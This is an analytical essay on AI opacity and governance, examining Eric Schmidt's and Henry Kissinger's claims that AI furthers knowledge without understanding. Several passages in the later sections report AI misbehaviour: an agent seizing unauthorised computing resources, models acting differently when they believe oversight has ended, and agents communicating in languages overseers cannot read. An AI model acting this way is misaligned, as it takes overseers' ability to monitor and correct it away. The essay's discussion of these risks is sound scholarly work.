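# Governing AI Systems We Do Not Fully Understand

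## The question and the terms it turns on

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build artificial intelligence by training it, which means that a program repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs are right. The result is a model, and frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They write software, summarise scientific papers and solve hard mathematical problems. Nobody, including the engineers who trained them, can fully explain how they do it. Legislators, regulators and the companies must still decide what people may do with them. How much anyone needs to understand first is partly an engineering question and partly a very old question about what it takes to know something.

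### The exchange at Stanford

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, offered an answer in 2024, when the economist Erik Brynjolfsson interviewed him in front of a class at Stanford University. Brynjolfsson's syllabus, *The AI Awakening* (2024), gives the date as 9 April. Stanford posted the video that August. Most of the attention went to Schmidt's remarks about working from home at Google, which Fortune (2024) reported as a reply to Brynjolfsson. Stanford then took the video down at Schmidt's request, as Sherin Shibu reported in *Entrepreneur*, but transcripts survive.

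Late in the interview, Brynjolfsson raised what he called a philosophical question. He recalled an essay that Schmidt had written the year before with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. As he summarized it, the essay argued that models have become so complicated that we do not really know what goes on in them. He then quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, "What I cannot create, I do not understand," and remarked that people now create things whose insides they do not understand. He asked whether the nature of knowledge was changing, and whether people would have to take the word of these models "without them being able to explain it to us." That wording comes from the fuller transcript, *Stanford ECON295/CS323 I 2024 I The Age of AI, Eric Schmidt*. An abridged transcript, Scraps from the Loft's *The Impact of AI Advancements*,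 omits "without," which reverses the question's meaning.

Schmidt did not take up Brynjolfsson's Feynman line and instead compared AI systems to teenagers. Parents know that their teenagers are human but can't quite figure out what they are thinking. Society has still managed to adapt, and teenagers eventually grow out of it. Similarly, Schmidt said, we will probably have "knowledge systems that we cannot fully characterize, but we understand their boundaries," meaning the limits of what the systems can do. He thought this was "probably the best outcome we can get." When Brynjolfsson pressed him on whether we would in fact understand those limits, Schmidt replied, "We'll get pretty good at it." He expected an industry to emerge in which companies use AI systems to attack other AI systems and find their weak points, including knowledge in them that people cannot otherwise detect.

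Schmidt makes two claims in that answer, and one could be true without the other. He predicts that full characterisation will not come, and he expects people to learn the boundaries well enough to live with the gap. Earlier in the same talk, he had described a difficulty for the second claim. A model may have learned something dangerous, such as a new way of combining chemicals, and nobody knows what to ask to bring it out. He called this "a core problem." As a remedy, he and his fellow advisers proposed to the Biden administration that developers be required to report any training run that passed 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations, a figure he said they had picked arbitrarily. Such a threshold measures how much computation went into a model but does not show what the model learned.

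### What the makers of a model know

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, explains how neural networks work and how developers train them. A neural network consists of layers of small processing units, called neurons because they are loosely modelled on brain cells. Each connection between two neurons has a strength, called its weight. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the products and passes on a result. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In a language model, the examples are mostly text and the task is to predict what comes next. Further training then rewards the outputs developers want and penalises the ones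 they don't. The product the public uses is an AI system, which includes more than a model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, filters and web access.

The makers of a model therefore know a great deal about it. They chose the architecture (the number of layers and how they connect), collected the data, and wrote the rule that adjusts the weights. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) stresses that none of this is mysterious, and that students in a first course on machine learning often have to program the training rule themselves. But nobody wrote the weights. As OpenAI says in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge."

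It is tempting to think that the trouble is one of access, and that anyone who could read the weights would have the explanation. A very small network shows why this is wrong. Suppose that a lender trains one on its records of past loans. (All the numbers here are invented.) The network has two inputs, the years an applicant has spent at the present address, *a*, and in the present job, *j*. It has two neurons, P and Q, each of which outputs zero whenever its sum comes out negative:

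P = max(0, 2*a* − 2*j*)

Q = max(0, 0.5*j* − 0.5*a*)

score = 0.5P + 2Q

The lender refuses anyone who scores above 3.

| Applicant | Years at address | Years in job | P | Q | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 | refused |
| Ben | 2 | 7 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | refused |
| Carla | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | accepted |

Ana asks why the lender turned her down. An employee who has the six weights can give her a complete and accurate answer: twice 7 is 14, subtracting twice 2 makes P equal 10, Q is negative and so counts as zero, and half of 10 is 5, which is more than 3. But Ana would not recognise any of this as a reason.

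With a network this small, a patient person can do better by using a little algebra to show that the score always equals the gap between the two numbers, whichever is larger. The weights jointly compute this rule, though no single weight contains it. The rule also supports predictions, for instance that Ana would have got her loan after four years in the job instead of two. But it doesn't explain why people with a large gap should fail to repay. Perhaps a recent change of job strains their income, or perhaps the pattern is an accident of this lender's old files. More algebra will not help, because nothing in the network shows the reason.

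A frontier model has billions of weights, compared with the lender's six. OpenAI notes that in an ordinary network each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions at once. A minute of algebra exposed the lender's rule, but no similarly quick method is readily available for a model of that size, though researchers have recovered some rules from some models. Henry (2026) points out in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, a blog post about a university event, that the common phrase "black box" combines two complaints: that we cannot look inside, and that we have not finished understanding what we see. Both apply to a customer who can only send text to a model and read the replies, while only the second applies to a developer who holds the weights.

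### A barometer in the hall

Most discussions of AI blur the differences between "know", "understand" and "explain", but the arguments about models depend on those differences. The example of an everyday instrument is enough to illustrate them.

For twenty years, a sharp fall of the needle on a farmer's barometer has come before rain. This morning the needle falls sharply, and the farmer correctly expects rain. On a common view, the farmer knows that it will rain, because knowledge is a true belief held on good grounds, and the reliability of the source may be grounds enough. Those grounds are the farmer's justification, which here is the barometer's twenty-year record. Philosophers call the view that reliability can suffice reliabilism. Others require more, for example that the farmer be able to cite the record when challenged. *Grounds for trust* (2019) applies reliabilism to computer simulations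 and asks whether a process that nobody can follow from end to end can still give us knowledge.

An explanation is an account of why something happens. A barometer's needle falls before rain because the air pressure has dropped, and air flowing towards the low pressure rises and cools until its moisture condenses into cloud and rain. A neighbour who thinks the needle falls because damp gets into the barometer and slackens a spring has an explanation that fits every fall they have seen, but it is false. Explanations of a model's behaviour carry the same risk. A language model will readily produce a fluent paragraph on why it gave an answer, but fluency is no evidence that the paragraph matches the computation behind the answer. Brynjolfsson worries about models that cannot explain themselves, and models that offer explanations nobody has checked are a further concern.

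Understanding something means grasping why it is so, well enough to say what would change if conditions changed. If the farmer carries the barometer to a cottage a hundred metres up the hill, the needle drops by about 12 hectopascals, as it might before a storm, though the weather has not changed. Someone who has only the twenty-year record will bring in the washing, while someone who understands that the barometer measures the weight of the air above it will reset the dial. The farmer's knowledge was real, but it held only in conditions like those in which the record was built up, and the record by itself did not show where those conditions ended.

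### Opacity, and three ways to reduce it

Most later writers start from the definition of opacity that Paul Humphreys (2009) gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, which is about simulations in science. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that matter to whether the result deserves belief. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science were essentially opaque to humans, since the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

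This definition makes opacity relative to a person, so the lender's network is opaque to Ana and transparent to whoever did the algebra. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) adds that the elements worth knowing also differ from person to person, and argues that for many people they are not the weights. Ana wants to know which facts about her counted against her, while an engineer looking for a fault wants different information. The definition also requires knowing *all* the relevant elements, and by that standard the barometer is opaque to nearly everyone who owns one. Calling a model opaque in Humphreys's sense is therefore a true but rather weak claim, and an objection to relying on the model needs a further premise about which missing element matters and why.

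The stronger sense is hard to apply to neural networks. Humphreys uses "impossible" to mean impossible in practice, given limited time and computing power. He also concedes that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists now have to simulate, the opacity of that step would disappear. A process can therefore be opaque in the stronger sense now and stop being so later. In later work Humphreys described a type of opacity peculiar to neural networks, which he called representational opacity and which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses. A term in a conventional scientific model often stands for something definite, such as a temperature or a rate of infection. No one can point to the part of a trained network that stands for the phenomenon, so no one can tell how the network accounts for it. Humphreys also said that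 we do not know the details of how the weights change during training. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* calls the training procedure transparent, but both can be right, because textbooks give the rule for each adjustment, while nobody has followed the billions of adjustments that the rule produced in a particular model.

A single notion of opacity gives little guidance on how to reduce it. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rule that turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data used. Creel leaves out secrecy and lack of expertise because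 she wants to describe the opacity that remains even for skilled people with full access, but a regulator will usually face secrecy as well.

Creel notes that a learning system involves two algorithms, so functional transparency has two parts when applied to a language model. The first algorithm is the one that does the learning, which developers know. The second is the procedure that training produced, such as how the model adds two numbers or decides whether a request for chemical advice is innocent. Developers mostly cannot state this second procedure, and they cannot look it up in the program because nobody wrote it.

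It is less clear whether language models are structurally transparent. The code that runs one is mainly a long series of multiplications and additions, and a programmer can read it. Someone with the weights and the input could in principle trace every step to the output, as the lender's employee did for Ana. Creel allows that for smaller networks this amounts, in a sense, to knowing how the code realises the algorithm, but she denies that it shows why the network succeeded or how much each neuron contributed. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) is stricter and holds that deep networks lack structural transparency too, since it is unclear how the weights realise the procedure the network has learned. The two accounts disagree mostly about what structural transparency requires, and neither treats a trace as an explanation. Humphreys had suggested that a process would become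 transparent if someone could slow it down and examine each step. Creel replies that a person could examine every step and still not see how the steps together produce the result.

Run transparency is the easiest of the three to achieve for a language model, and the least discussed. It means knowing which version of the weights was in use, what the user typed, what hidden instructions the operator put before it, which documents the system fetched from the web, and what the chips did. Creel's examples show that a run can go wrong even when the algorithm and the code are correct. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons. Courts use risk scores that count a defendant's earlier arrests, and where police arrest people of one race more often for the same conduct, the bias enters with the data. An investigator who had only the code would find neither fault. Good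 records can provide much of the information needed, and keeping them requires no theory of how the model works.

Creel insists that the three kinds of transparency are independent. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports her as holding that anyone who tries to reduce opacity must consider all three. That is fair but incomplete, since she also argues that one kind alone can be enough for a particular goal. This second point matters more for governing because it shifts the question from whether a model is transparent to what somebody needs to find out.

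### The model and its results

So far, "understanding" has meant understanding the model. Schmidt's phrase "knowledge systems" also points to the knowledge people get from the model, and failing to understand that knowledge is different from failing to understand the model.

Understanding a barometer is different from understanding the weather it predicts. An instrument maker may know how the sealed metal capsule swells as the pressure outside it falls, but have no idea why low pressure brings rain. A meteorologist may know why it rains without knowing how the barometer works. The lender who has done the algebra is like the instrument maker, because he understands the network but still doesn't know why the gap between two dates should predict default. In mathematics, the reverse can happen. If a model produces a proof, mathematicians can check it line by line and may come to see exactly why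 the theorem holds, while knowing nothing about how the model found the proof.

In other cases both kinds of understanding are missing, and one gap contributes to the other. Creel describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, who were considering neural networks to sort collisions. The detector registers about 600 million collisions a second, and the physicists keep about 100. If a network does the sorting, nobody can reconstruct why it kept one event and threw away another, and some physicists called the prospect a nightmare. Their complaint is partly about the model, because sorting errors would be hard to catch, and partly about physics, because a network might separate interesting events from dull ones very well while giving physicists little insight into what makes an event interesting. Testing can address much of the concern about errors, but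 it doesn't give physicists that insight.

Doctors have similarly mixed reasons for wanting explanations. Creel reports that they often decline to use diagnostic networks that produce results without explanations, even where studies have shown that the networks reduce error. A doctor who refuses may doubt the model, or may accept its output but still want an explanation of the patient's condition that would guide treatment. A hospital would need to know which reason applies to persuade the doctor to use the network.

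### What governing consists of

*Seeing without knowing*, an article on the accountability of algorithms, lists ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. It questions the common assumption that seeing into a system, knowing how it works and being able to govern it go together. Whether they do for AI depends on what we mean by governing, which covers at least four different jobs.

Governing AI systems requires someone to set rules. For example, a legislature might forbid lenders to refuse applicants because of their race, or a developer might forbid its chatbot to help with weapons. These rules concern conduct and consequences, so people can write them without understanding how a system works internally, but a rule is of little use if no one can test whether it is followed.

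Someone has to check compliance. For the lender's network, this is a matter of algebra, since the rule covers every possible applicant. Checking a frontier model mostly means trying inputs and looking at outputs, and the results may not carry over to untried inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in Computer Weekly, warns that models' behaviour "is often difficult to predict, even for developers", and describes an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world.

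If the lender turned Ben away unlawfully, a court must decide whether responsibility lies with the lender, the firm that built the network or perhaps the firm that sold the data. The court will want to know who decided to use the network, for what purpose, and after what tests. Those are facts about people and records, much closer to Creel's run transparency than to the learned algorithm.

Finally, someone must be able to correct the model or withdraw it. The lender can change a weight and work out exactly which applicants it will affect. A developer who retrains a frontier model to remove a fault changes a great many numbers that nobody can read, and has to test the model again to learn what else changed. Withdrawing a model requires no insight into its weights. Dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (2026) reports that Schmidt, when asked about a future in which people could no longer understand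 what AI systems were doing, said to switch it off. That would still require a working switch, a person with the authority to use it, and some way for that person to know when to do so.

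## Kissinger and Schmidt's argument that AI separates knowledge from understanding

The essay that Brynjolfsson recalled at Stanford was one stage of a longer argument. Henry Kissinger began it alone in 2018, prompted by a program that mastered a board game in ways he could not follow. Schmidt was still revising the argument in 2025, two years after Kissinger's death, but by then he was writing about AI systems that escape their owners' control and hardly mentioned explanation.

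### How the argument developed

In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, Kissinger (2018) recalls that he nearly skipped a conference session on AI but stayed because the speaker was describing a program that had taught itself to play Go. He wondered whether humanity might end up like the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not understand. He worried that AI might misread its instructions, that it might change how people think, and that it might reach its goals without being able to explain its conclusions. The later texts develop the third worry.

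One passage in that essay contains an ambiguity that remained in the argument. Kissinger imagines a driverless car that must kill either a grandparent or a child, and asks whether it could explain its choice. He says a truthful car might answer that it doesn't know. Or it might answer "You would not understand", because it was trained to act and not to explain. But that reason doesn't support the second answer, since a car that wasn't trained to explain itself may still be following a rule that any driver could understand.

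In 2019, Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher published *The Metamorphosis* in The Atlantic. Their main example was AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules and from games against itself. In less than a day it became the best player in the world, and it made moves that people found counterintuitive or simply wrong. Kissinger had earlier asked whether AI would be able to explain itself. They answered that current systems are poor, "perhaps inherently" so, at teaching people what they have found or at justifying it. They compared AI to the oracle of Delphi, whose cryptic messages people had to interpret. They listed remedies they had discussed, including auditing AI systems and keeping humans involved in reading X-rays.

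*The Age of AI* (2021), by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, moved the argument from games to science. Its new example was an AI system that found an antibiotic by analysing molecular properties that human scientists did not understand. In an interview about the book, TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*, Kissinger said that AI arrives at a correct conclusion, "But you don't know why." The book also introduced the theme of dependence, describing how people had come to rely on the technology "slowly, almost passively", a line that an interviewer for PBS (2022) read back to Schmidt. Nye (2021), a political scientist, called the book fascinating and read it as a warning that AI will challenge the primacy that human reason has had since the Enlightenment.

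The fullest version of the argument appeared in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, published in The Wall Street Journal in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. Later writers quote this sentence from it: "Inherently, highly complex AI furthers human knowledge but not human understanding". Within days, Berkowitz (2023) endorsed the essay in *The New Human-Machine World* and went further, writing that knowledge was again becoming "humanly unknowable", as it had been when it belonged to God.

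*Genesis* (2024), which Kissinger wrote with Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, came out a year after his death. Its contribution is mostly political. Publishers Weekly's review, *Genesis*, quotes the authors' fear that machines whose conclusions nobody understands might "catalyze a return to a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority." The review also calls the book "warmed-over", which is partly fair. The book even reuses the earlier comparison to the Incas, replacing them with the Aztecs meeting the conquistadors. Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025) retells the Aztec version.

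In *Why Kissinger Worried About AI* (TIME, November 2025), Schmidt presents the concern as one of control. He describes three developments that reinforce one another: models that reason step by step, agents that carry out plans on their own, and models whose weights anyone can download and modify. In one of his scenarios, a business owner leaves an agent running overnight to improve a supply chain, and by dawn it has taken far more of the company's computing resources than anyone authorised. Nobody stopped the agent, and an explanation of its reasoning would come too late to help the owner. Schmidt also mentions research in which models behaved differently when monitored than when oversight appeared to have ended. He doesn't connect this research with his Stanford remark about understanding a system's boundaries, though it bears directly on whether anyone can learn those boundaries.

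### The 2023 argument in premises

The Wall Street Journal essay is written as a warning, and its authors never set out their reasoning in order. It can be reconstructed like this:

1. AI models give results without showing how or why they reached them.
2. Since the Enlightenment, people have trusted scientific knowledge because others could test and teach each step towards it.
3. Highly complex AI inherently adds to human knowledge without adding to human understanding.
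4. People who cannot question an authority's reasons end up obeying it.

Kissinger and Schmidt conclude that AI's results will need an entirely different kind of justification, and that people need a practice of interrogating them. The reasoning is sound enough in form, but how much of it holds depends on two premises: that trust used to rest on steps people could follow, and that AI offers no such steps. If both are true, trust must rest on something else or turn into submission.

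### Results without reasons

The first premise described ChatGPT well in early 2023, when the chatbot gave no sources. The Wall Street Journal essay reports that its authors asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology. One title was real but had the wrong date, and the rest were convincing inventions.

That experiment casts doubt on the other half of their claim, that AI furthers knowledge. On the reliabilist view, the farmer knows it will rain because the barometer has a good record. ChatGPT's record on references was terrible, whereas AlphaZero's record at chess was excellent, as anyone could confirm by counting wins. The authors' most convincing cases all have some check that doesn't depend on the model: a chess game ends in checkmate, and a laboratory can test whether a compound kills bacteria. People can then know that a result is right without knowing how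 the model got it. The authors also asked ChatGPT about Russia's role in European stability and received answers they called "seemingly thoughtful". Those answers have no comparable check, so a reader may gain neither knowledge nor understanding from them.

The premise also no longer holds for many of the results that models produce, though it is still true of how they work. The reasoning models that Schmidt described in 2025 work through a problem in steps before they answer, and users can ask them to justify a conclusion. That justification can be sound, as a valid proof is, even if it doesn't match the computation behind the answer.

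### Trusting what other people have checked

According to the second premise, people trusted Enlightenment science because each step was "testable and teachable". In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig raised the difficulty of who can do the testing. He argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if there is good reason to think that someone else has it. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, reporting an experiment that none of them could have carried out alone. Many of them would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. If knowledge required a person to check every step, no one, including the people who ran the experiment, would know its result.

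Knowledge and understanding were also less closely linked in the past than the authors suggest when they say the two "moved in tandem". Isaac Newton's law of gravitation let astronomers predict the motions of the planets. Newton understood the orbits well enough to say how they would differ if the masses or distances changed, but he did not know why masses attract each other and declined to propose a cause.

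Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, answer the objection that scientists have always depended on others. They are responding to Hardwig and to a recent paper by the philosopher Ortmann, who holds that relying on AI requires only that its reliability be established. They reply that when a scientist depends on a colleague, someone in the community still understands the work, and others can question, contradict and hold that person to account. If no human understands an AI system's output, nobody can fill that role. The mathematician Alexander Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, makes a similar point by comparing unchecked results to promissory notes. Mathematicians accept such results every day, but anyone with the training could redeem them by reading the proofs, whereas a result that nobody can read has to be taken on faith.

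The reply that "you can ask the expert" is a good one because other experts can do the asking. A layperson who questions one of Hardwig's physicists usually can't judge the answer, so the questioning protects the layperson only because other physicists can do it. No single expert needs to understand an entire result, either. Gamburd discusses the classification of the finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra whose proof runs to some ten thousand journal pages by about a hundred authors. No one person has read it all, but each part has been understood by someone, and mathematicians have spent thirty years rewriting the proof so that one person might understand all of it.

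So the second premise needs amending. In science, there has generally been someone who can test and explain each step, even if most people who rely on the result cannot. The amended premise survives Hardwig's objection, and AI can break the arrangement it describes, because a model can supply a step that no person has understood. But this premise requires less than the authors' language implies. There must be enough competent people in the right places, but citizens and ministers don't have to follow the reasoning themselves.

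Another part of the reply concerns accountability. Heidari and Mohseni observe that an AI system has no reputation at stake when it makes claims and cannot be sanctioned as a colleague can, but its developers can be held to account. A legislature could make a developer responsible for errors even if no one has explained the model.

### Unexplained, unexplainable and beyond human grasp

Everything distinctive about the argument depends on the word "inherently". Something is unexplained if nobody has explained it yet, unexplainable if no explanation is possible, and beyond human grasp if an explanation exists that no person could understand. The fact that a model's workings are unexplained today is no reason to call the gap between knowledge and understanding inherent.

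In their Wall Street Journal essay, Kissinger, Schmidt and their co-author first claim only that the reasons for a model's particular features "remain unknown", and they leave open whether anyone will ever discover the process. A few paragraphs later they call mysteries that AI has solved "unexplainable", and in the next sentence they say that AI "inherently" separates knowledge from understanding. In 2019 the same three authors had written "perhaps inherently", and they give no new argument for dropping the "perhaps". Further on they return to a weaker claim, calling AI's outputs "difficult to explain", and they consider what would follow if models became "fully interpretable", which could happen only if the opacity of models is not inherent.

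Kissinger and Schmidt come closest to an argument when they remark that the complexity of models has been doubling every few months. Complexity does make explanation harder, but physicists can explain the pressure of a litre of air with a handful of quantities, even though it contains far more molecules than anyone could follow. Counting a large model's weights cannot settle whether it also has a simpler description at a higher level, as the lender's small network did.

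The essay also conflates the model with its results. It says that "riddles are solved by processes that remain unknown", and infers that the mysteries become unexplainable. The unknown processes are inside the model, while the mysteries are about proteins, bacteria or numbers. A chemist can investigate why a compound kills bacteria without knowing how a program came to suggest it. Gamburd recounts a comparable case in which mathematicians took a solution to one of Paul Erdős's problems, found with a model in 2026, and turned it into a readable paper.

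Gamburd is nevertheless the most determined supporter of the thesis. He thinks it can be tested in mathematics, because "knowledge without understanding" has an exact meaning there. His test case is a proof OpenAI announced in September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. A proof-checking program had certified the proof, but when Gamburd wrote, as far as was publicly known, no one had read all 166 pages. He concedes that people presumably can read them, so this proof counts as unexplained, but he fears proofs too intricate for anyone to understand in a lifetime, and he expects them soon.

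Gamburd gives a better reason than any in the 2023 essay. Developers train models on mathematics by rewarding any proof that the checker accepts, whether it is clear or tangled. If Gamburd is right, models will increasingly produce proofs that people can't follow. But developers choose what to reward, and they could reward clarity too, though this might make the models less powerful. Gamburd also ties the turning point to a human decision, which comes when journals publish such a proof, a prize rewards it and mathematicians build on it. Neither point makes the gap between knowledge and understanding inherent in complex AI.

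The authors' conclusion can stand without the word "inherently". People must still decide today whether to rely on results that nobody can yet explain, and they need grounds for doing so. Dropping the word removes the claim that this condition is permanent, which gave people a reason not to look for explanations.

### Does opacity make people obey?

Schmidt raised the fourth premise as a question in the Computer History Museum's *What Is Real?*, asking whether people would just accept AI and "treat it like a god". In 2023 he and his co-authors predicted that people would be overconfident in AI, citing "automation bias", the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. They expected the bias to be strongest where AI produces authoritative-sounding text.

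Automation bias can be very large. In *Automation bias in mammography*, which Heidari and Mohseni cite, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The researchers deliberately gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the images. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 per cent to under 50 per cent.

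These figures are alarming, but they don't quite establish the premise. The radiologists deferred even though they could have questioned the advice, since they had the image in front of them and were trained to read it. The experiment also didn't compare a system that gave reasons with one that didn't, so it can't show that missing reasons caused the deference. Creel reports that other doctors refuse to use diagnostic networks that offer no explanation. Opacity seems to make some people defer and others refuse, and people may defer even to fully transparent advice because it is usually right or because they are busy.

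The results partly support Kissinger and Schmidt's call for "rigorous training and copious practice" in challenging AI, since experience gave the radiologists some protection. But using AI may weaken the competence needed to challenge it. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI assistance understood the concepts less well, were worse at finding errors, and saved no significant time.

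Marc Rotenberg thinks the 2021 book encourages the obedience it warns about. In *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, his review in Issues in Science and Technology, he complains that the book lacks the alarm of Kissinger's 2018 essay. He reads it as telling people to accept an AI system's refusal of credit or a job interview without explanation, and he quotes its suggestion that declining to use a system that outperforms people may come to look "perverse or even negligent". He responds with Immanuel Kant's motto for the Enlightenment, "Dare to know!", and Kant's dislike of guardians who judge on other people's behalf. Rotenberg's quotation points to a cause of obedience that the premise leaves out. If a hospital might treat a doctor who overrides the machine as negligent, she has a strong reason to comply, however well she understands the machine.

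Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman object more harshly in a review for The American Prospect (2021). They argue that the book mystifies AI by presenting it as superhuman and inevitable, and so hides the companies that build and profit from it. They connect this with Schmidt's interests, including his years of promoting Google's technology to the military. Those interests don't make the book's premises false, and the reviewers' picture of AI as brittle and oversold is less accurate now, given proofs such as the one Gamburd discusses. But they are right to ask who holds the authority. The lender who refused Ana chose to use the network and could choose to give her a reason. Describing her as facing a mysterious intelligence would understate the lender's responsibility.

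### What interrogating an answer involves

The 2023 essay is vague about the practice it recommends. It says people should "probe the AI methodically" and assess how far its answers deserve confidence. Much of this amounts to recording where a model is right and wrong, which would give people knowledge in the reliabilist sense without improving their understanding. The essay also calls for accessible ways of comprehending and challenging a system's processes, but doesn't specify any.

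Heidari and Mohseni are more definite, at least for science. They distinguish verified findings, whose correctness has been checked by accepted methods, from understood findings, which members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. Under their proposal, researchers who report a result found by AI would have to state whether any human can explain why it holds. Researchers who rely on a finding nobody understands would have to say so, so that later papers don't present it as better understood than it is. Funders would pay for work to turn verified findings into understood ones, starting where failure would be damaging or hard to reverse.

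Heidari and Mohseni's scheme lets people use a result before they understand it. It also avoids treating science as one block that is either understood or not, which makes it more useful than the contrast in the 2023 essay. Its weak point is the label, because authors may sincerely believe they understand a result when they don't. Heidari and Mohseni answer that reviewers and examiners can catch a false claim of understanding by asking questions, but this again requires people able to ask them.

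### When Schmidt would pull the plug

At Stanford, Schmidt thought that people could live with systems they cannot fully characterise, provided they understand the boundaries. But in *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, an interview with Nathan Gardels for Noema magazine, he said that, in his view, the limit is reached when agents communicate and act in ways that humans do not understand. He said that AI agents will begin to work together, and that some people believe they will develop their own language. At that point, he said, "we won't understand what the models are doing", and he asked whether the answer was literally to unplug the computer.

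Taken at face value, the two positions conflict. Nobody fully understands what happens inside a single model now, so if a lack of understanding were enough to justify unplugging a system, it would also justify unplugging the models Schmidt praised at Stanford.

A more charitable reading distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding what it does. Parents cannot see what a teenager is thinking, but they can hear what the teenager says and notice when he comes home. People similarly learn a system's boundaries by watching its behavior, and when several agents work together, much of that behavior consists of messages to one another. If those messages are in English, an engineer who knows nothing about the weights can still read that two agents are planning to copy a customer database, but if the agents use their own code, the engineer may find out only after the database has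 been copied. On this reading, Schmidt can do without an explanation of the model as long as he can follow its behavior, which he can no longer do when agents use a language he cannot read. The two remarks are then compatible, but knowing a system's boundaries requires more than the Stanford answer suggested, because people must also be able to interpret what they observe.

Schmidt has not kept to one trigger for shutdown, however. In December 2024, Fortune reported him saying that people should seriously think about unplugging a system once it can improve itself. A system might do that while still writing readable notes, and agents that are not improving might invent a private shorthand. He also told Gardels that the change would be cumulative, with no single day when people would realise it had happened. A shutdown rule would need to be more precise, for example by banning agents from exchanging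 messages that human overseers cannot read.

Someone would have to enforce even that rule, and in the same interview Schmidt says that monitoring is too hard for humans alone and that AI will end up checking AI. Suppose one model translates the other models' private language into English. The engineer can read the messages again, but only by trusting a model whose workings nobody can fully explain. Its record on messages with known meanings would give her some reason to trust it, but wouldn't establish that its translations stay accurate when the agents discuss something new.

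## Does building a system show that we understand it?

At Stanford, Brynjolfsson treated AI as a puzzling exception to Feynman's line about creating and understanding. Because building a model is not enough to understand it, a regulator who wants to know how it works cannot simply ask the company that trained it.

### What Feynman wrote

Near the top of his blackboard, Feynman had written "What I cannot create, I do not understand", as a photograph shows (Caltech Archives, *Richard Feynman's blackboard at time of his death*, 1988). He gave no explanation, but the board also had the line "Know how to solve every problem that has been solved", which Colosimo (2012) used as the title of a post for a McGill University library blog. Together, the two lines look like a physicist's rule for studying. Feynman probably meant that he understood a result only if he could work it out himself on a blank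 page. "Create" would then mean "derive" rather than "manufacture".

Feynman makes being able to create a thing a requirement for understanding it, but he does not claim that creating it is enough. Language models, which people have created but do not understand, therefore refute only the converse claim, that whoever can create a thing understands it. A counterexample to Feynman's claim would be something that people understand but cannot create.

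Feynman seems not to have believed the converse, that if we can create something, we understand it. He could derive the results of quantum mechanics as well as anyone alive, yet he said that nobody understands the theory.

### Makers and what they know

Other people did believe the converse, that making something lets us understand it. Philosophers call this idea maker's knowledge. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in 1656 that we can prove things in geometry because we draw its lines and figures ourselves, and in political philosophy because "we make the commonwealth ourselves". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’ Philosophy of Science*, he thought that scientific knowledge requires knowing a thing's actual causes, and that makers learn these by attending to what they do as they build. In his view, people can know only the possible causes of things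 in the natural world, because God made it.

Giambattista Vico, a professor of rhetoric in Naples, put the idea more memorably in 1710, when he claimed that the Latin words for "the true" (*verum*) and "the made" (*factum*) were interchangeable, or "convertible". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico* explains that he was attacking the followers of Descartes, who expected certainty about nature and doubted that anyone could have it about human culture. Vico reversed this, arguing that God knows nature because he made it, and that people can know laws and institutions because they made them. He does not appear to have thought that people can know *only* what they make.

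Hobbes held that we understand what we make, but only under a condition that trained models do not meet. The construction must be in the maker's own power, so that the maker "does no more but deduce the consequences of his own operation" (quoted in Gauthier, *Hobbes on Demonstration and Construction*). A geometer who draws a circle with a compass knows why its radii are equal, because she kept the compass open at one width. A developer cannot deduce in this way why a model refused a request, because she did not choose the weights. Trained models therefore do not refute Hobbes's claim, but it covers much less than the general idea that building a system shows we understand it. It may not even cover his own example of the commonwealth, since a parliament can be surprised by how people avoid a tax even though it chose every word of the law.

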